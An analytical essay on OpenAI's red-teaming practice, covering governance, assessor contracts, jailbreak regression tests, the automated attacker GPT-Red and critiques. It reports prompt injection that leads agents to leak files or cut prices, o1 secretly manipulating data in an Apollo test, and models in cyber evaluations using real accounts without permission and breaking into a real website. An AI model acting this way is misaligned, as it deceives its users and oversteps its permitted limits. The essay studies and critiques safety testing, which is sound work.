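OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments that the advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leadership and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases. OpenAI describes the committee as independent and chose Zico Kolter, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, to chair it. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations, and red teamers have no formal role in the process.

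The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* made the role of red teaming more explicit. Every model it covers goes through automated evaluations. If the advisory group wants more evidence, it can request one of several "deep dives," including expert red teaming. Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

In the white paper's conclusion, Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks". They don't say who should set these thresholds or what should happen when a model crosses one.

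The 2025 revision shows why it matters who sets them, because OpenAI could make every change itself. It dropped the low and medium ratings, which it said had played no operational part in its work. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, the only category in which GPT-4o had reached medium, saying that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. The revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. According to Fortune (2025), the revision split AI safety and security experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

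Part of the outside framework has since come from law. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. However, it defines the risk tiers itself and uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached one. It says it "may solicit" outside experts' views but makes no general commitment to do so.

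In individual cases, OpenAI has come closer to the accountability that Ahmad and colleagues wanted. When outsiders reviewed its testing of the gpt-oss models, OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A similar record for red teaming would show which serious findings were unresolved at release and who had accepted the risk.

The company's own thresholds can still delay a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks to strengthen protections, after judging that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the highest in its framework. After a recommendation from the advisory group, leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

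### How independent the outsiders are

The white paper claims that outside experts reduce conflicts of interest. Readers can examine this claim using some of the terms on which outside organisations test OpenAI's models, which the company published in November 2025. These terms are for third-party assessors and may not apply to every red teamer. Members of the Red Teaming Network also sign non-disclosure agreements, but it is unclear whether the same publication rules apply to them.

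Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, which OpenAI says allow it to share confidential information they need for their work. They must also get OpenAI's written approval for publications. OpenAI says this review is meant to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy. Both reasons are legitimate, especially when a report might reveal how to misuse a model. But a right to approve reports, unlike a right to comment on them, lets OpenAI block publication of findings about its own product.

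The contract excerpts suggest that this control is greatest when assessors have the deepest access. They treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential, along with any work an assessor produces using them. "Non-public" includes versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. A helpful-only model, which OpenAI normally does not release, would apparently remain non-public even after the ordinary version launches. Assessors would therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish some of the most informative results about a model's capabilities. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model may be obsolete by then.

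OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models. It argues that assessment needs stable funding, but says some organisations decline the money. Payment never depends on the results, which removes the most obvious incentive to give a favourable verdict. However, assessors who want further work or early access still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

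These arrangements have not kept all unfavourable findings from the public. Apollo Research published a report on o1, and OpenAI summarised it in the system card. In one test, which Apollo designed to provoke such behaviour, o1 had a goal that conflicted with its user's and secretly manipulated data in 19% of cases. The published result is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't approve only favourable reports. It is weaker evidence about the approval process as a whole, because outsiders can't see which reports OpenAI delayed, changed or refused to approve.

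The case for red teamers' independence is probably even weaker than the case for assessors', because assessors at least choose their own methods, while red teamers usually work within a campaign that OpenAI designed.

### Past findings as regression tests

Even if OpenAI does not act on a finding as a tester would like, it can keep the prompt and try it on later models. Software developers call this regression testing when they rerun old tests to check that a new version has not brought back an old fault. OpenAI used it for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, aiming to ensure that all jailbreaks from previous testing periods "remain covered".

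OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "no material regressions" on the historical jailbreaks tested. Neither cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier reports nor systematic variations on established attacks led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. This is a better outcome than with the visual synonyms, which resurfaced in early versions of DALL-E 3.

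OpenAI's internal red-teaming searched for new attacks and found additional jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations against them. Much of this work used the model's reasoning and OpenAI's confidential safeguard policies. Four private red-teaming firms had less information, though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which considered both how far an attack got past the policies and how much of the model's ability remained. The firms may have found lesser weaknesses, and their result does not invalidate the internal findings.

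A saved jailbreak also becomes a less informative test once OpenAI has trained a model to resist it, because the model may have learned to recognise that attack without becoming generally more robust. In a separate set of jailbreak tests for Astra, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Excluding some of the human testers' findings from training would similarly help keep regression tests informative.

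## Acknowledged limits and outside criticism

Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming alone is "not a panacea for risk assessment", and they list six limits. They offer remedies for some of these and do little more than warn about the others.

One limit is that findings go out of date. OpenAI keeps changing its models after testing, so a problem that testers reported may have disappeared, and an update may have introduced one that nobody looked for. Ahmad and colleagues advise readers to bear this in mind but give no rule for how large a change should lead to new testing.

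Red teaming takes a lot of staff time and money, so smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale. The proposed remedy is to turn the findings into automated evaluations. This makes later tests cheaper, but an organisation still has to pay for the first round of red teaming.

Red teaming can also cause testers psychological harm or make them less productive, because they have to think like attackers and read or look at harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, but don't describe what support OpenAI's own testers receive.

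Red teaming can produce dangerous knowledge, such as a jailbreak that few people know about. To manage this "information hazard," OpenAI recommends strict access controls and responsible disclosure. These measures make it harder for outsiders to check the findings.

Early access to a model may give testers an unfair advantage, because many have research or business interests in the same field. A non-disclosure agreement can delay publication, but testers still know what the model could do. Ahmad and colleagues write that the issue "needs addressing" but propose no specific solution.

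The last limit is that testers need more expertise as models improve. Fewer people can tell whether an answer about advanced biology is dangerous or merely sounds convincing, and jailbreaks may take more effort to find. The shortage of qualified testers makes the problem of early access worse, because the people who can judge such answers are often active researchers with a lot to gain from seeing the model first.

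### Automation as a remedy

Ahmad and colleagues hope that better automated red teaming will ease "some of these limitations", though they don't say which ones. They expect it to let people focus on the most valuable work and spend less time reviewing harmful content. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the white paper that automated attackers at the time often repeated known strategies or came up with new ones that didn't work.

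Automated red teaming had improved a great deal by July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models, mainly through prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read during a task, such as an email or web page. The instructions might tell the agent to send private files to an outside server.

GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defender models. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack while completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have earned the reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

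OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios that it had not used in training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did in 13%, but OpenAI does not report how much time or how many attempts each side had. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real machine. It got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

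OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Because GPT-Red had also supplied the training data, a person with a different approach might succeed more often. But success rates also fell for a type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered. They reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 and were below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

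These results support part of the hope that Ahmad and colleagues expressed. An automated attacker can test every new version of a model, which helps keep findings current, and it spares people much repetitive work. It is less clear that automation solves the problem of cost. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which a small organisation could not afford. GPT-Red is itself an information hazard because it could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5, so OpenAI keeps it internal.

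Automation probably helps least with the shortage of expertise. Software can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong server, but checking whether a biological protocol would work may require a specialist or a laboratory. Similarly, the attackers in OpenAI's 2024 paper on automated red teaming rarely achieved the specific goals they were assigned. OpenAI continues to use human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red.

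### Tested and released versions

OpenAI's release of o1 in December 2024 showed how quickly findings can go out of date. External red teamers had tested only a near-final version, and OpenAI did not explain this in the system card it published on 5 December.

Readers noticed that o1 did worse than the earlier o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own benchmarks. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced an exchange in which an OpenAI employee with the pseudonym Roon said that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the released version, and that this version should be better. On 19 December, OpenAI added a section to the o1 system card listing which tests it had run on which version. The card explicitly does not cover an improved o1 that OpenAI had launched on 17 December, less than four weeks after the white paper.

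The gap was smaller than the title of Mowshowitz's post suggests. OpenAI ran its automated safety evaluations, which included jailbreaks collected from human red teamers, on the version it released on 5 December. It had therefore checked known attacks on the released model but had not let outside experts look for new ones. One of the late changes made o1 better at following instructions, so it might also have become better at following harmful ones.

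According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, external red teamers tested a near-final version of the model, and the company decided that the risk recommendations were still valid for the release.

In April 2025, red teamers testing o3 compared several models' answers to prompts containing images. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that the red teamers received several checkpoints of each new model during the campaign and that OpenAI combined the results. The safety score for "o3" is therefore an average over different versions, and readers cannot tell whether the last version was safer than the first.

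Larger changes to a model may also not show in its name. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested "o3-preview" in December 2024. Its *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 was different from that version. The test measured ability, not safety, but someone could similarly misapply an early safety result to the later product.

### How much time testers get

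In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported testers' concerns that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarised the investigation, reported that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some had less than a week, and quotes a current tester who said OpenAI should now be "more cautious, not less".

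A former employee told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice" to release a model other than the one evaluated, according to Outsource Accelerator. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was concerned about the company's commitment to test specially trained versions of its models. Such tests can show how far someone could push a model towards misuse. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run them only with older, less capable models.

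OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

In 2025, OpenAI gave more detail in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. It said that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. For the longest continuous access given to any assessor, OpenAI chose "more than 2 weeks", the middle of five options. Some assessors could use a version without safety filters or a helpful-only model. In the same survey, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

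The survey answer and the newspaper report can both be true. OpenAI's answer gave the longest testing period, so other testers may well have had less than a week. METR spent 15 days on o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI gave assessors launch candidates, which is useful only if they have enough time left to test them, but its system card attributes METR's results to earlier checkpoints.

Short tests can make a model look less capable than it is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested o3 with only simple agent software and expected better performance with more effort. METR had seen this with o1, whose performance rose significantly once METR adapted its software to the model. Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. METR had received an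 earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before the release.

The contrast between six months and a few days oversimplifies the history of OpenAI's external red teaming. The GPT-4o campaign ran for almost four months in 2024. Red teamers had access to the first o1 models from early August to mid-September, and to versions of the full o1 from October to early December. Testers had much less time with any single version, because each period covered a succession of snapshots. The evidence does support the criticism that some outside testing in 2025 was too short.

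METR also doubts that more testing time would be enough. It wrote that testing capabilities before release is "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", and suggested testing models during development and checking whether they hide their abilities.

### When a model leaves the test

The six limits include harm to testers and the spread of dangerous information, but not harm that the model causes during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted outside intended boundaries in cybersecurity evaluations by two outside organisations.

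The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access while the agents tried to break into simulated networks. It named the systems they were allowed to attack but did not tell them how they could use the open internet. The institute identified 19 events outside the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real online accounts and services without permission, and the rest involved another developer's models. Staff noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

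In the other case, Irregular, a security company, told the models that they had no internet access, but it had connected them by mistake during set-up. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular's audit was still under way and had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

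Both evaluations used models with reduced safeguards. The white paper's comparison of access levels doesn't mention that such a model may need stronger containment. This concern was less obvious in 2024, when models were much worse at acting on their own. OpenAI would now call the two evaluations third-party assessments, but a red team testing an agent with internet access would face the same danger.

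OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of high-risk tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and what should make testers stop. GPT-Red's training does not obviously prevent the kind of overstepping seen in the institute's test. It had made GPT-5.6 Sol better at resisting instructions planted by an attacker, but in the test the model was pursuing its assigned task.

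### Responses to the white paper

MIT Technology Review covered the white paper and OpenAI's companion paper on automated red teaming when they came out. It quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, who argued that nobody can properly test a general-purpose model because it has so many possible uses. Ahmad replied that the companies and developers who build on OpenAI's models must test them too.

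Ahmad's answer is reasonable but incomplete. A hospital knows much better than OpenAI how its doctors will use a chatbot. But the white paper concedes that organisations with fewer resources may not manage this kind of red teaming at scale. They also normally receive only the finished product, so they cannot compare it with versions that have fewer safeguards. Ahmad's answer would be stronger if OpenAI shared more of its own testers' findings with them.

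Nazneen Rajani, whose 2023 red-teaming article Ahmad and colleagues cite, raised a different objection in the same coverage, doubting that GPT-4 was suitable for testing itself. Her objection applies to the companion paper, in which one GPT-4 model devised goals for attacks on another. GPT-Red's later success shows that one OpenAI model can find many weaknesses in another, at least where software can verify the result, but two similar models might still both fail to recognise the same kind of harm.

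The trade press was more favourable. VentureBeat praised the two papers for combining human expertise with automated techniques. It also attributed to Ahmad and colleagues a sentence about the value of adding human insight to automated testing, but that sentence does not appear in the arXiv version of the white paper. OpenAI referred to its red teaming work in its February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, though this is little evidence of how others received the work.

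### Criticism of AI red teaming in general

The best-known academic criticism, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* by Feffer and colleagues, came before the white paper. They examined cases from industry and the research literature, and found that "red teaming" referred to very different activities. Organisations differed in why they tested, what they tested, who did the work and what they did with the results. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming is valuable and that companies may do it well in private. They object to presenting it as a cure for every possible risk, which they think verges on "security theater". They offer a bank of questions that organisers can use to plan and report their work.

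Ahmad and colleagues cite this criticism when they write that red teaming is no panacea, and they thank Feffer for his advice. They also answer some of his questions by explaining how OpenAI chooses testers and decides how much access to give them. Their approach to disclosure is weaker, since they suggest only that developers "might choose" to publish the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples. If a company can choose what to publish, outsiders still can't easily distinguish thorough testing from testing done for show.

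In 2025, the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance published *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which broadened the argument. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public red teaming events. They found that organisers usually let the public evaluate only existing systems, so participants had no direct say in what companies built. They saw some value in the events as public education, but wanted red teams to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that will use it, as well as the model's answers to prompts.

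Blili-Hamelin had also advised on the white paper. In its conclusion, Ahmad and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that more work is needed to include the public's views on how models should behave and on the policies behind them. They don't propose how to do this. Recruiting a more varied group of experts would help OpenAI notice more problems, but it would not give the public a say in which problems are acceptable.

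Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in a finished model. They propose red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. For example, a team might ask at the first stage whether the problem needs AI at all, and examine at the design stage how users could come to rely on the system too much. They want lawyers, managers and ethicists to take part alongside technical staff.

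The critics' description of the field fits OpenAI only in part. The white paper covers filters, interfaces and whole products, and OpenAI has used red teaming to find problems such as overreliance. But its campaigns start once there is a model to test, after OpenAI has decided to build it and spent much of the money. Outside testers can still influence the safeguards or perhaps delay the release, but they can't affect the decision to build the model.
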